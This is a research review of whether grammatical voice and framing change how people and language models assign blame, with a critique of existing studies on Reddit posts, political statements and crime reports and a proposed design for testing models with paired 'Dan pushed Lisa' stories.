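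Xi and Singh (2023), in *The Blame Game*, studied 32,696 later posts from the same forum. They trained a statistical model to predict whether readers would blame the narrator, and reported how each feature was related to the odds of blame (the probability of blame divided by the probability of no blame). Blame was more likely the more often the narrator was the agent (odds ratio 1.93) and less likely the more often the narrator was the patient (odds ratio 0.53).

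These ratios describe the effect of an extreme change. If the measure is a simple proportion, as Xi and Singh's description suggests, the ratio of 1.93 compares a narrator who is never the agent with one who always is. For a post with the average 38 per cent chance of a verdict against the narrator, that change would raise the chance to 54 per cent. A more realistic increase of ten percentage points in the narrator's share of agent roles would raise it to about 39 per cent. The evidence for the agent effect is borderline (p = .05, compared with .03 for patients), and these are two of 40 such estimates for narrators and their opponents.

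*The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* compares American appellate opinions on sexual offences with opinions on other crimes against people. Following the psychological research, it treats making the victim the grammatical subject as a sign of victim-blaming. It found no clear change in language that it could attribute to the movement. But the measure assumes a link between grammar and blame that itself needs testing. A judge who writes "The victim testified that he threatened her" makes the victim the subject while reporting evidence against the defendant.

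### Why these correlations cannot show that grammar causes blame

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the way someone describes a situation seems to influence how readers assign blame. Their data can't establish this, because every post describes a different event. The bride's friend who writes "I was removed from the bridal party" uses the passive because somebody removed her, and readers may decide she isn't to blame for the same reason. Readers might well have reached the same verdict if she had written "They removed me from the bridal party".

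The author's own opinion could also produce the correlation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who feel guilty may describe themselves differently, and that readers may respond to this self-blame more than to what the author did. Xi and Singh offer guilt as an explanation for their results too. Zhou and colleagues also point out that authors may deliberately choose their grammar to look innocent.

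The information leakage view doesn't depend on causation. If guilty narrators write differently, a reader can learn something from how they write, even if changing the grammar would never change a verdict. But the Reddit data don't show that grammar is informative in this way either. They link grammar to readers' verdicts, not to independent facts about who was in the wrong, and they don't show that grammar adds anything once someone has read what the post says happened.

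A better test would have many people describe the same event, as Bohner's students did. Their avoidance of "rape" as a verb was a better guide to how responsible they held the woman than their use of the passive, which was a poor one. This suggests that a writer's choice of words is better evidence of the writer's judgement than the choice between active and passive.

### The reply from invariance

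A defender of invariance can accept that wording sometimes carries information and still not want a model to use it, because writers with a stake in the verdict can exploit the cue. *Playing with words* (2021) tested whether people do this when money is at stake. Participants who stood to receive money from someone else could choose the words that described that person's options. They chose a version with the word "steal" more often than chance. Those who chose it knew it was likely to earn them more, and would not have chosen it if they had been the ones deciding.

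Sher and McKenzie found something similar in preliminary experiments about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants who had to persuade someone to choose a programme certain to save 200 of them were more likely to describe the outcomes as lives saved. In another experiment, which involved no persuasion, 81 per cent of those who preferred this programme described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred a gamble. The wording was evidence of the writer's preference, but a writer could also use it to influence the decision.

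People can learn to ignore such cues. *Friend or Foe?* (Leong and McKenzie, 2018) put 146 students in pairs, in which one student chose how to describe a quantity and the other guessed its usual level. When both scored for a correct guess, the wording was informative and the guessers used it. Neither was true when the describer scored only for wrong guesses. All the pairs played the cooperative rounds first, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the change. The students also knew exactly how their interests conflicted, whereas a chatbot has to infer from the story what the narrator wants.

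If users discovered that a model was more lenient towards narrators who wrote "I was removed" than towards those who wrote "they removed me", some would switch to the passive. The passive would then reveal less about what happened. The fairness objection also applies when everyone is honest. Suppose victim-focused accounts were slightly more likely to come from writers with doubts about the victim. A model that relied on this pattern would give Lisa extra blame because of how other people write.

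How much weight the model should give to wording also depends on the question. If the user asks "What probably happened to Lisa?", the model can use the wording to infer what the officer knew. But if the user asks "Assuming that this account is accurate and complete, how much is Lisa to blame?", the user has ruled out any missing facts that the wording might hint at. If the model still blames her more after "Lisa was forced by Dan" than after "Dan forced Lisa", information leakage can't justify the difference.

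Many tests leave this assumption unstated. Hwang and colleagues define a framing effect as a change in judgement when the presentation changes but the facts do not. The researcher knows that the facts are the same, but a model given only one version lacks that information. Its judgement may reflect a reasonable guess about what the writer left out. In ordinary use, the model can state that guess, for example by pointing out that the police report never identifies who pushed Lisa. The user can then correct it, which is impossible if the only sign of the guess is a slightly higher blame rating.

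## Whether models' judgements move, and why

No published experiment appears to have compared a current language model's blame ratings for two versions of a story, one with the victim as the grammatical subject and one with the perpetrator. So nobody yet knows whether "Lisa was forced by Dan" leads a model to blame Lisa more than "Dan forced Lisa" does. The closest studies either changed the voice without asking about blame, or asked about blame but changed something else. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, for example, asked about blame after changing the point of view, which flipped about a quarter of verdicts.

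### The voice of a prompt

The appendix of *Contextual StereoSet*, by Abhinaba Basu and Pavan Chakraborty, has a small test of voice. In one scenario, someone walking through an unfamiliar neighbourhood sees a thief break into a parked car. The model predicts whether the witness will go to the police, call a relative or knock on a neighbour's door. In another, it predicts which of three job candidates most hiring managers would prefer. Basu and Chakraborty worded each scenario in four ways. The table shows the most common answer to each, in per cent:

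| Construction | Witness goes to the police | Managers prefer the Harvard graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| Full passive | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| Agentless passive | 75.8 | 86.1 |
| "Get" passive | 77.5 | 87.5 |

They conclude that models, like people, are sensitive to how a sentence presents the agent. They think the full passive produced the most visits to the police because naming the agent makes an event seem more serious. But the active version also names the agent ("someone breaking into a parked car"), and its figure is only one point higher than the agentless passive's.

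Chance could also have produced the whole pattern. Basu and Chakraborty give no sample size or significance test for the police question. The hiring question had 352 answers for each wording, and the largest of the six gaps between wordings was 4.8 points. With that many answers, a gap at least that large between two given wordings would arise by chance about one time in eight. For a 4.8-point gap to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the study would have needed about 570 answers for each wording, or about 1,000 after correcting for the six comparisons.

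One gap in the hiring test looks more reliable, but a single model in a single setting could account for most of it. Models chose a candidate from Howard University who had led diversity initiatives in about 16 of the 352 answers after the full passive and in none after the "get" passive. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. But they came from four models in eight settings, with about 11 answers from each of the 32 combinations, so a model that always chose this candidate in one setting would add about 11 to the count.

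The hiring sentences also differ in more than voice. In the active version, a company "is hiring for" a position, while in the passives the position "is being filled" or "is getting filled". Hiring managers appear only in the full passive.

GPT-3.5 showed one larger effect, predicting a visit to the police 13.2 points less often after "a car was broken into" than after "someone broke into a car". The difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the same answers went into the table, with equal numbers from each model, the other three models must have moved by about 3 points in the opposite direction on average. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the edit removes the agent as well as changing the grammatical subject. The models were also not asked to judge the thief or the car's owner.

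### Political statements in new forms

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested the effect of grammar more systematically, though on politics. It asked four small open models how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with each of 239 policy statements of the kind that voting-advice websites use. One statement says that event organizers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. The source dataset already included two rewrites of each statement. Huang and colleagues had another model write up to four more and checked the results by hand.

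The two existing rewrites reverse the meaning, one by adding "not" and the other by substituting an opposite such as "unable". Of the four new ones, which are meant to preserve the meaning, one switches between active and passive and keeps any agent named in the original. Two are clefts, which split a sentence to single out one part of it ("It is the vaccination certificate that organizers..." and "What the organizers... should be able to request is..."). The last turns the verb into a noun, so organizers "make a request for" the certificate.

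For each version, Huang and colleagues averaged 30 answers. Their variance figures give the typical size of the shift:

shift = √(average of (mean rating of original − mean rating of rewrite)²).

In points on the seven-point scale, the shifts were:

| Model | Verb becomes a noun | Active/passive | "What" cleft | "It is" cleft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.63 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
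| Qwen3, 4B | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

These shifts are much larger than sampling noise, since two averages of 30 answers to the same statement would typically differ by less than 0.1 points. But the shifts are smaller than the differences between policies. In the 4B Gemma model, where the passive had its largest effect, ratings of two different statements typically differed by about 2.1 points.

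It is less clear that the change of subject caused the shifts. Turning the verb into a noun, as in "make a request for", keeps the organizers as the subject, yet in three of the four models changing the voice moved ratings by only about 0.1 points more than this rewrite did. Most of the passive's effect in those models may therefore come from rewording alone. In the fourth, the smaller Gemma model, the passive had a considerably larger effect than the noun version. The comparison is rough, because Huang and colleagues could change the voice of 194 statements but could turn the verb into a noun in only 122.

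Some of the passive sentences are also clumsy. In the paper's printed example, the certificate "should be able to be requested", which literally gives the certificate an ability. A model might agree less with a policy because it is worded oddly.

Squaring each difference also removes its direction. If the passive raised agreement with half the policies and lowered it with the rest, this measure would show a large shift. The claim about Lisa is that she gets more blame when she is the subject, but a model's judgements could change a lot with grammatical voice without showing that tendency.

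The larger models seem steadier. The highest flip rate among the six rewrites was 27.0 per cent in the smaller Gemma model and 19.0 per cent in the larger one. For Qwen, it was 23.0 per cent in the smaller model and 14.3 per cent in the larger. But the larger models also took a clear side less often. Huang and colleagues counted a flip only if the model took a clear side on both versions, so a rewording that moved a model from agreement to neutrality would not count.

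### Models that predict what readers will think

Before people asked chatbots for moral verdicts, researchers trained language models to predict how a text would affect its readers. In *Dead or Murdered?*, Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues (2022) surveyed readers about who seemed responsible in descriptions of gender-based violence from Italian newspapers, then trained regression models to predict the answers. The title illustrates how wording can imply responsibility, since "murdered" implies a killer and "dead" does not. The abstract reports that different wordings produce different perceptions of responsibility and that a model can predict those perceptions.

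The sentences came from reports of different crimes, so the wording and the events varied together. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (2023), a follow-up on automatic rewriting, partly deals with this by pairing sentences about the same case, one conveying more blame of the perpetrator than average and the other less. It keeps only pairs that cover the same part of the story, such as the violence itself or the police investigation. This leaves 2,571 pairs, or 304 if no sentence appears twice.

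These pairs are still far from minimal, because two journalists describing one killing can choose different verbs, mention different details and either name the killer or leave him out. Many of the blame scores are also model predictions rather than readers' ratings. In the 2022 survey, 240 people rated 400 sentences, and the best of the trained models predicted scores for another 7,754.

*Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (Kreiss, Wang and Potts, 2020) describes *SuspectGuilt*, a collection of 1,821 short crime reports from local American news sites, all rated by people rather than models. Readers used a slider from 0 to 1 to rate how likely it was that the main suspect was guilty and how strongly the report's author believed the suspect was guilty. They also highlighted the words that had influenced them. Nearly every report got at least five ratings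 of guilt.

Agreement between readers appears low in Kreiss and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as high. On the question about guilt, the average squared error within a story was 0.0313. When they shuffled the ratings among the stories at random, the error rose only to 0.0353. The story people had read therefore accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in their answers, and for about 7 per cent on the question about the author. The rest came from differences between readers or from noise. A model trained on the average ratings can learn how a typical reader responds, but it will often be wrong about a particular reader.

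Kreiss and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to predict the ratings. They estimated which words a version trained only on the ratings relied on, and these did not closely match the words readers had highlighted. The models predicted guilt better when they were also trained to predict the highlights. The mismatch may be partly because people don't always know which words influenced them. For example, a reader who blamed Lisa more because of the word order would be unlikely to highlight it.

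Both projects are about how accurately a model predicts human reactions. They don't show whether a general-purpose chatbot asked for its own opinion would blame a victim more when the victim is the subject of the sentence.

### Three possible causes

If a current model did blame Lisa more after "Lisa was forced by Dan", the reason would matter. The model might have misread the sentence and thought Lisa was the one who used force. It might have read the sentence correctly but followed an association between certain words and blame that it learned from its training text. Or it might have inferred something about the writer.

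A misreading is a fault under all three views of how a model should respond. An association that people also have might be what a psychologist wants in a simulated reader but not what Lisa wants in an adviser. An inference about the writer can be reasonable, but only where the wording carries information.

### Mistaking who did what

A model that always took the first noun as the agent would misread passive sentences. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models track who is the agent and who is the patient.

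Denning and colleagues wrote 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and made two variants of each. One was passive ("the author was saved by the lawyer"), which changed the word order but not who saved whom. The other swapped the two people ("the author saved the lawyer"). They fed the sentences to four models and compared the patterns of internal activity. If a model's activity mainly reflects who saved whom, the pattern for the original should be more similar to the pattern for the passive than to the pattern for the swapped sentence.

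In all four models, the reversed sentence was a closer match to the original than the passive was. This held for most individual sentences, even in Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, where the estimated share was between 77 and 91 per cent. When 117 students rated the similarity of such pairs, they judged the passive to be closer to the original.

A second experiment tested whether the roles were present but hard to detect. Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 constructions that ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They trained a simple classifier to tell from the models' activity whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, and tested it on constructions it had not seen. For most layers, its accuracy was above the 50 per cent expected from guessing but below 60 per cent.

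The classifier did much better with BERT's attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on each of the others. Using the best head, it was right 79 per cent of the time. In most constructions, that head linked the verb more strongly to its agent than to its patient, wherever the two stood in the sentence. BERT, at least, can therefore distinguish agents from patients, even though its overall representation of a sentence reflects grammar more than these roles. Denning and colleagues could not run this test on the other three models, which process text in one direction only.

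This is limited evidence that a model would misjudge Lisa. A model needs grammar to predict the next word, so grammar can dominate a representation that still contains enough about the roles to answer a question correctly. The four models date from 2018 to 2023, and none had the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A current model is unlikely to name Lisa when asked who did the pushing in "Lisa was pushed by Dan". Mistakes are more likely in a long account with several people and many pronouns, and a comprehension check on one sentence would not catch them.

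Rare misreadings could look like a small bias. Suppose a model gives Lisa 10 per cent of the blame when it reads the story correctly and 90 per cent when it mistakes her for the perpetrator. If it makes that mistake in 4 per cent of its runs on the passive version and never on the active one, her average share is 3.2 points higher for the passive version, which is almost exactly the size of Niemi and Young's effect on readers. The cause would be clear from the individual answers, because most would be the same for both versions and a few would be 80 points higher for the passive.

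### Associations between words and blame

Language models learn from a lot of text in which people accuse, excuse and explain, so they could easily learn which verbs go with which explanations. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* found that ChatGPT, like people, tended to attribute the cause to Gary after "Gary scared Anna" but to Anna after "Gary feared Anna".

ChatGPT therefore had some form of implicit causality, the tendency that Niemi and colleagues measured in people with "Bob coerced Amy because...". This doesn't mean the model would blame whoever it expects the explanation to be about. After "Bob congratulated Amy because...", the natural continuation is about Amy, and nobody is at fault. Testing for a link would require measuring both expectations and blame in the same model, to see whether it blames the victim more after verbs that lead it to expect an explanation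 about her.

As with human readers, implicit causality does not explain well why a model's judgements would shift between "Dan forced Lisa" and "Lisa was forced by Dan", because both use the same verb. But a model might associate the passive form "was forced" with innocence, because people often write "I was forced to" when they are making an excuse. That association would lead the model to blame Lisa less in the passive sentence, the reverse of what Niemi and Young found in human readers.

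A model could learn such patterns from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". Xi and Singh found that readers put less blame on narrators who described themselves with less powerful words, and that words related to dominance were associated with more blame. A model trained on the posts and their verdicts could learn to treat dominant language as a sign of guilt. But as with their results on agents and patients, the posts describe different events. Someone who writes that they "ordered" a flatmate to leave has probably done something more domineering than someone who "asked".

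Writers might also create associations on purpose. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) observe in *Assert, don't describe* that animal-welfare advocates' writing is increasingly used to train language models. They measured how ten linguistic features changed a very small Llama model's preference for reasoning that favours animals.

The best evidence that an association can move a verdict concerns gender. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* reports what happened when researchers changed the sex of the people in disputes from the forum and asked four models whether the poster was in the wrong. When the other party became a woman, the odds of a verdict against the poster rose in every model:

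| Model | Odds of a guilty verdict multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek | 3.5 |
| Llama-70B | 8.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.2 |

Multiplying the odds in this way would raise a poster's chance of a guilty verdict from 10 per cent to between 23 and 51 per cent. Making the poster a woman lowered the odds of a guilty verdict, but by less. In Qwen-32B alone, changing the other party's sex altered 4,613 verdicts.

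Confusion over who did what can't easily explain this, since the sentences kept their structure and verbs. It is harder to rule out that, when a man and a woman quarrel, models might be inferring a difference in strength or power that the post doesn't mention. But an effect that favours women whether they wrote the post or are the other person in it looks more like a general association.

Gender bias also complicates any test that uses Dan and Lisa. A model that favours women might assign Lisa so little blame in every version that changing the grammatical subject would have no visible effect. Swapping the names, so that Lisa forces Dan, would separate the effect of the grammar from that of the victim's sex.

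An invented verb would help isolate the effect of grammar further. Researchers could define "dax" in the prompt as "to make someone get into a car against their will". The model would have no earlier associations with the verb, so these could not explain a difference between its judgements of "Dan daxed Lisa" and "Lisa was daxed by Dan", though associations with passives in general might. The definition would have to avoid making either person the grammatical subject.

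### Inference about the writer

*SuspectGuilt* asked readers what they believed about a suspect's guilt and what they thought the author believed. Readers' own beliefs leaned towards guilt, but their answers about the author clustered near the middle of the scale, perhaps because people expect journalists to seem impartial.

Kreiss and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which hedges such as "allegedly" changed what readers thought a story's author believed, but not how guilty they thought the suspect was. In *SuspectGuilt*, readers highlighted such words more when explaining what they thought the author believed than when explaining their own view. They seem to have noticed the author's caution and attributed it to the conventions of crime reporting.

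Researchers could ask a model the same two questions. If "Lisa was forced by Dan" changed its answer about the writer's opinion but not its own judgement of Lisa, it would be treating the wording much as those readers treated "allegedly". If only its own judgement changed, an inference about the writer would probably not be the cause. If both changed, the cause would remain unclear, because a model that came to blame Lisa for some other reason might assume that the writer blamed her too.

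Inference may also explain GPT-3.5's answers about the car break-in. Someone who sees "a car being broken into" may not have seen the thief clearly, and so may have less to tell the police than someone who sees "someone breaking into a car". In the story, the perpetrator then runs away, which leaves little support for this reading. Still, a model could sensibly predict slightly fewer visits to the police in the agentless version, regardless of how much it blames thieves.

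Wording sometimes reveals more about a publication than about an event. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) grades 63,926 Chinese news headlines by how dramatic their framing is. Headlines that used suspense, threat or several manipulative devices at once made up 6.8 per cent of those from the Xinhua news agency and 17.2 per cent of those from Jingchu Net. In a sample with equal numbers of headlines from each, about 72 per cent of these dramatic headlines would come from Jingchu Net. A model that rated an accident as more serious because of such a headline would be treating evidence about the source as evidence about the accident.

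*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* examines whether headlines bias models' severity ratings less when the models also get the article. The bias should shrink if models use the headline to guess at missing facts, but it could persist if they associate dramatic words with serious events. However, the headlines vary in their numbers and evaluative words, not in their grammatical subject.

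### Tracing a shift inside a model

For models with public weights, researchers can also look for the cause inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes its results, called activations, to the next. Huang and colleagues used a method called activation patching. They ran a model on an original statement and saved the activations, then ran it on the rewritten statement but replaced the activations at one layer with the saved ones. If the answer moves back towards the original answer, the saved activations from that layer contained enough information to undo the shift.

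They scored each replacement by

R = 1 − d_after / d_before,

where d is the distance between the model's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 7 and its probabilities for the original statement. The distance counts how much probability has moved and how far along the scale. A score of 1 means that the replacement fully restored the original answer, 0 that it made no difference, and a negative score that it made the shift worse.

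Replacing a layer's full output restored the original answer best in the middle and later layers. Replacing the output of only one part of a layer worked much less well. Replacing the last layer's full output is certain to restore the answer, whatever caused the shift, because the model computes its rating from that output at the end of the prompt, where Huang and colleagues made the replacement. The result is therefore informative only in showing how much earlier the restoration begins.

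Huang and colleagues traced the effect of voice only in the smaller Gemma, because too few answers flipped under the passive in the other three models to analyse. In general, rewrites that kept the meaning left much the same trace as rewrites that reversed it. The researchers take this as a sign that different changes in wording reach the final rating by a shared route. It also means that the method, used this way, cannot distinguish a change in what the model understood from a change in how it responded to the same understanding. By the end of the prompt, a misreading, an association and an inference would all have become a tendency towards one rating.

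Replacing activations earlier in the sentence, at the names or the verb, could reveal more. If restoring only the activity that marks Dan as the agent brought Lisa's blame back down, confusion over roles would be the likely cause. Denning and colleagues found attention heads that carry information about these roles, but did not test whether the heads affect a model's output. Huang and colleagues replaced activations only at the final position because active and passive sentences have different numbers of words, which makes it hard to match their activations.

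Researchers have to rely on questions to study closed models. Yu and colleagues ask about responsibility and blame in separate tasks, and they label their cases with the judgements that are supposed to come first, such as whether a person intended the harm or had control over it. Applying this method to Lisa's case could show which judgements a change in wording affects. If the passive version lowered the model's estimate of how freely she acted, the wording would have affected the model's account of the events. If only the blame changed, an association would be the more likely explanation.

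The answers might not reflect how the model reached its verdict. A model can produce a sequence from cause to control to blame because its training data contains many such explanations. Yu and colleagues take their sequence from theories of human judgement, including one by the psychologist Kelly Shaver in which justifications and excuses reduce blame in the final step. They don't assume that these theories describe how a language model works.

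The stage of training at which a bias appears could also help identify its cause. When Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, only the chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". If a model blamed Lisa more when she was the subject of the sentence, but only after its training as a chatbot, the text it first learned from could not fully explain the bias. If the version trained only on that text already did so, the bias might have come from the people who wrote the text.

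## How to test a model for the effect

The basic test is to give a model two versions of one story that differ only in grammatical subject. For example, one version could be "Dan approached Lisa outside a bar, followed her to a bus stop, pushed her against the shelter and robbed her", and the other "Lisa was approached by Dan outside a bar, followed by him to a bus stop, pushed by him against the shelter and robbed by him". The verbs and events are the same, and Lisa does nothing in either version. Changing "Dan followed Lisa" to "Lisa walked ahead of Dan" would give her an action, as changing "takes" to "accompanies" did in the human experiment.

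Every sentence about the two people should switch between active and passive together, because a model may not react to a single passive in a long account. This isn't possible with some stories, as Huang and colleagues found with their policy statements. It is better to drop a story that sounds odd in the passive, since the model might be responding to the oddness.

### Separating the subject from everything else

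*Contextual StereoSet* used both full and agentless passives but asked nothing about blame. To separate the effect of the subject from the effect of naming the agent, a test needs four versions:

| | Agent named | Agent not named |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is the subject** | Dan pushed Lisa. | Someone pushed Lisa. |
| **Patient is the subject** | Lisa was pushed by Dan. | Lisa was pushed. |

The versions that don't name the agent need separate stories. If Dan is already standing next to Lisa, "Someone pushed Lisa" suggests that somebody other than Dan did it. In these stories, nobody should know who pushed her, and the questions should refer to "the person who pushed her".

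Even the comparison between "Dan pushed Lisa" and "Lisa was pushed by Dan" changes two things at once, because Lisa becomes the subject and the verb becomes passive. A different set of sentences can separate them:

| Sentence | Subject | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Dan gave Lisa a kick. | Dan | Active |
| Lisa received a kick from Dan. | Lisa | Active |
| Lisa was given a kick by Dan. | Lisa | Passive |
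| A kick was given to Lisa by Dan. | The kick | Passive |

If being the subject raises Lisa's blame, her blame should be higher in both sentences that begin with her name. If the passive voice raises her blame, it should be higher in both sentences with "was given", even though the kick is the subject of one of them. The sentences aren't perfectly matched, because one uses "received" instead of "gave". "Got" would be a worse substitute, since people often get things that they asked for.

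Clefts help to separate being the subject from coming first. "It was Lisa who Dan pushed" puts Lisa first but keeps Dan as the subject of "pushed". If this sentence raises her blame as much as the passive does, her prominence is a likelier cause than her grammatical role. "It was Dan who pushed Lisa" emphasizes Dan and keeps him as the subject of "pushed", so comparing it with the plain active sentence shows the effect of emphasis alone. One drawback is that people normally say "It was Dan who pushed Lisa" when there was some doubt about who did it, so a cleft can imply a dispute that the plain sentence doesn't.

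The set also needs some pairs that differ in a fact, such as "Dan pushed Lisa" and "Dan bumped into Lisa", to detect a model that gives every story the same answer. Some trivial rewordings, such as "near a bar" for "outside a bar", would show how much ratings change after any edit.

### Do the two versions report the same facts?

The researcher who wrote the pairs is a poor judge of whether both versions describe the same event. It is better to show each version to people who haven't seen the other and ask them factual questions, such as who pushed whom, whether the push was deliberate, and whether Lisa could have walked away. If readers of one version are more likely to think she could have, the versions differ in content and the researcher has to drop the pair. A different group can then read the two versions side by side and say whether one could be true and the other false.

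Both groups are necessary because people comparing the versions directly will probably agree that they mean the same thing, even if each version on its own leaves readers with a slightly different understanding. Twenty readers per version would be enough to detect a large difference within a pair but not a small one, so the researcher should also average the answers across all the pairs.

Automatic rewriting makes this check more important. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* used GPT-4o to change the sex of the people in Reddit disputes. In an audit of 50 rewrites, all conveyed the other party's sex correctly, but 8 per cent failed to convey the intended sex of the post's writer. Mechanical Turk workers rated the naturalness of 100 rewrites at an average of 4.2 out of 5. Collecting such ratings for the active and passive versions would let a tester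 check whether a model's judgements shift more on the pairs with the clumsiest passives.

A test of wording should keep stories where people disagree over who was to blame, since a small change in wording probably has the most effect on those. Yu and colleagues had two psychology experts judge every question independently, and their benchmark keeps only the 86.8 per cent of questions on which the experts chose the same label. Discarding the rest makes sense for measuring accuracy, which requires a right answer.

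### Names, genders and order

Both versions of a story use the same names, so a bias towards women can't by itself create a difference between them, but it can hide one or change its size. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* covers 11,270 disputes. Changing someone's sex flipped 5.2 to 19.1 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64 to 73 per cent of those flips favoured women. Making the poster a woman cut the odds of a verdict against her by 9 to 52 per cent, though the sex of the other party mattered more.

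Each story should therefore appear in all four combinations: a man pushing a woman, a woman pushing a man, a man pushing a man, and a woman pushing a woman. If the passive raises Lisa's blame but not Mark's, the effect depends on more than grammar. Some stories should also involve people who aren't couples, because changing one partner's sex turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex one, and a model may respond to that instead. The gender study dealt with this by repeating its analysis on 6,855 non-romantic disputes. Having a woman as the other party still raised the odds of blame in all four models, while the leniency towards female posters remained statistically significant in three.

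Names suggest age, class and ethnicity as well as sex. Drawing them at random from a long list, as Yu and colleagues did for their scenarios, stops the result from depending on what a model associates with any one name, such as "Dan".

The order of people and options needs the same care. Oh and Demberg repeated an experiment on self-driving cars, in which a model chooses which of two groups should survive a brake failure. They found that the earlier experimenter had not assigned the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" evenly. When the choice was between people and pets, saving the pets was Case 1 about three-quarters of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to prefer pets to people.

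Oh and Demberg rewrote the code so that each option was equally likely to come first. Several apparent moral preferences then disappeared, and some models were choosing roughly at random on most of the dimensions. One version of OLMo, a small open model, picked "Case 2" 99 per cent of the time. The models in this study are now old, but the flaw was in the materials and would have shown up with any model that tended to choose one label.

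In a test about Dan and Lisa, the equivalent mistake would be to list Lisa first whenever the story is about her. The question about blame might list "Lisa, Dan and circumstances" after one version and "Dan, Lisa and circumstances" after the other. A model that gives a few extra points to whoever comes first would then seem to respond to the passive. Half the questions after each version should list Lisa first and half Dan, and any rating scale should run in each direction half the time.

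### What to ask

No single question is enough. These five would cover most of what a shift could mean:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How responsible was Lisa for what happened? | 1 to 7 |
| How much is Lisa to blame for what happened? | 1 to 7 |
| How much of the blame belongs to Lisa, to Dan and to circumstances? | Percentages adding up to 100 |
| Who pushed whom? | Two names |
| Complete the sentence: "Lisa was pushed by Dan because..." | Free text |

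The ratings need matching questions about Dan to show whether a model that blames Lisa more also blames Dan less. "What happened" is deliberately vague, since "How responsible was Lisa for being pushed?" would put her back in the subject position. The sentence the model completes has to match the version of the story it read, so half the time it would begin "Dan pushed Lisa because...".

Asking about responsibility and blame in separate conversations prevents the model from adjusting one answer to fit the other, as some participants in the human experiment may have done.

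The question about who pushed whom should follow the blame question in the same conversation, so that the researcher can identify the runs in which the model misread the story. It won't catch every misreading, because a model may read more carefully when asked directly.

Invented verbs are useful because they carry no associations, but they make the check especially important. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people and models learned the made-up verb "blorked" from active sentences only. People then handled it equally well in the active and the passive, but the models were less accurate in the passive. Defining the verb in the prompt might work better than the extra training those models received. Even so, if a model blames Lisa more after "Lisa was blorked by Dan", it may just have misidentified who blorked whom.

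Adding a line to the prompt would help test the view that wording is evidence. Half the prompts should include "This account is accurate and complete", which leaves the model no missing facts to infer. Some of the others could identify the writer as Lisa, Dan's lawyer or a police officer. If the model's answer depends on inferring why the writer put Lisa first, it should vary with the writer's identity.

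### When Lisa gets no blame at all

A model may give Lisa 0 per cent of the blame for being robbed, whatever the wording. That is a good answer, but the score cannot fall any lower, and it may hide a weak tendency to blame her more. In the gender study, one model cleared the poster in 96 per cent of cases, which limited how many of its verdicts could change. Testers can address this by including stories in which both people did something wrong, such as one in which Lisa insulted Dan before he pushed her, or by measuring blame indirectly.

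Research on people gives some reason to try this. *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame* (Hafer, Rubel and Drolet, 2019) showed 254 Americans a video of a young woman who had lost her legs and hands after sepsis, a severe infection. The video left out how she caught it. Half the participants expected a second video showing her doing well, and the other half expected only more about her condition. The idea was that continued suffering threatens people's belief that the world is just, which tempts them to blame the victim.

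When asked directly, the two groups blamed her equally little, at about 2.3 out of 7. Participants also rated how likely various things were to have caused the infection. Those who expected her to go on suffering gave higher ratings to causes she could have avoided, such as a tattoo from an unlicensed parlour (3.44 against 2.95), but not to causes that were harder to avoid, such as stepping on a nail. A second experiment with 296 people had the same result, though the gap was smaller (3.12 against 2.82).

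In a third experiment, Hafer and colleagues asked people what they thought the questions were for. Of those who had answered the direct questions, 61 per cent mentioned blame or something like it, compared with 9 per cent of those who had rated the possible causes. People were apparently willing to say that she might have had a risky tattoo because it didn't seem like blaming her.

A chatbot might show the same split if it was trained not to blame victims. Consistent with this, Hosseini and colleagues found that models were reluctant to call something a patient's "fault" even when they judged the patient responsible. But an indirect measure is easier to misread. Someone who thinks a tattoo caused the infection may just be making a medical guess. In the first two experiments, ratings of avoidable causes correlated only modestly with direct blame (.30 and .39).

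One indirect measure is how the model completes a sentence such as "Lisa was pushed by Dan because". The completion "she had ignored his warnings" explains the push by Lisa's conduct, while "he was drunk" explains it by Dan's. A completion can refer to Lisa without blaming her, so someone has to decide whether each one describes something she chose to do and could have avoided.

That may be hard to do consistently. Hafer and colleagues also asked an open question about how the woman had caught the infection, but they left the answers out because they couldn't find a reliable way to sort them. Adding a fixed list of possible causes and having the model rate each one would be safer. In a pretest, people would rate how avoidable and how plausible each cause is, to make sure the avoidable causes aren't also the most plausible. Hafer and colleagues did this with 50 people before their main experiments.

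Grammar can also affect completions for reasons unrelated to blame. After "Lisa was pushed by Dan", a model may mention Lisa next because the sentence is already about her. To check for this, the researcher can end the prompt with "and afterwards" instead of "because". Suppose switching to the passive raises mentions of Lisa by 15 percentage points after "because" and by 14 after "and afterwards". Almost all of the increase after "because" then comes from Lisa being the topic of the sentence rather than from a change in causal attribution.

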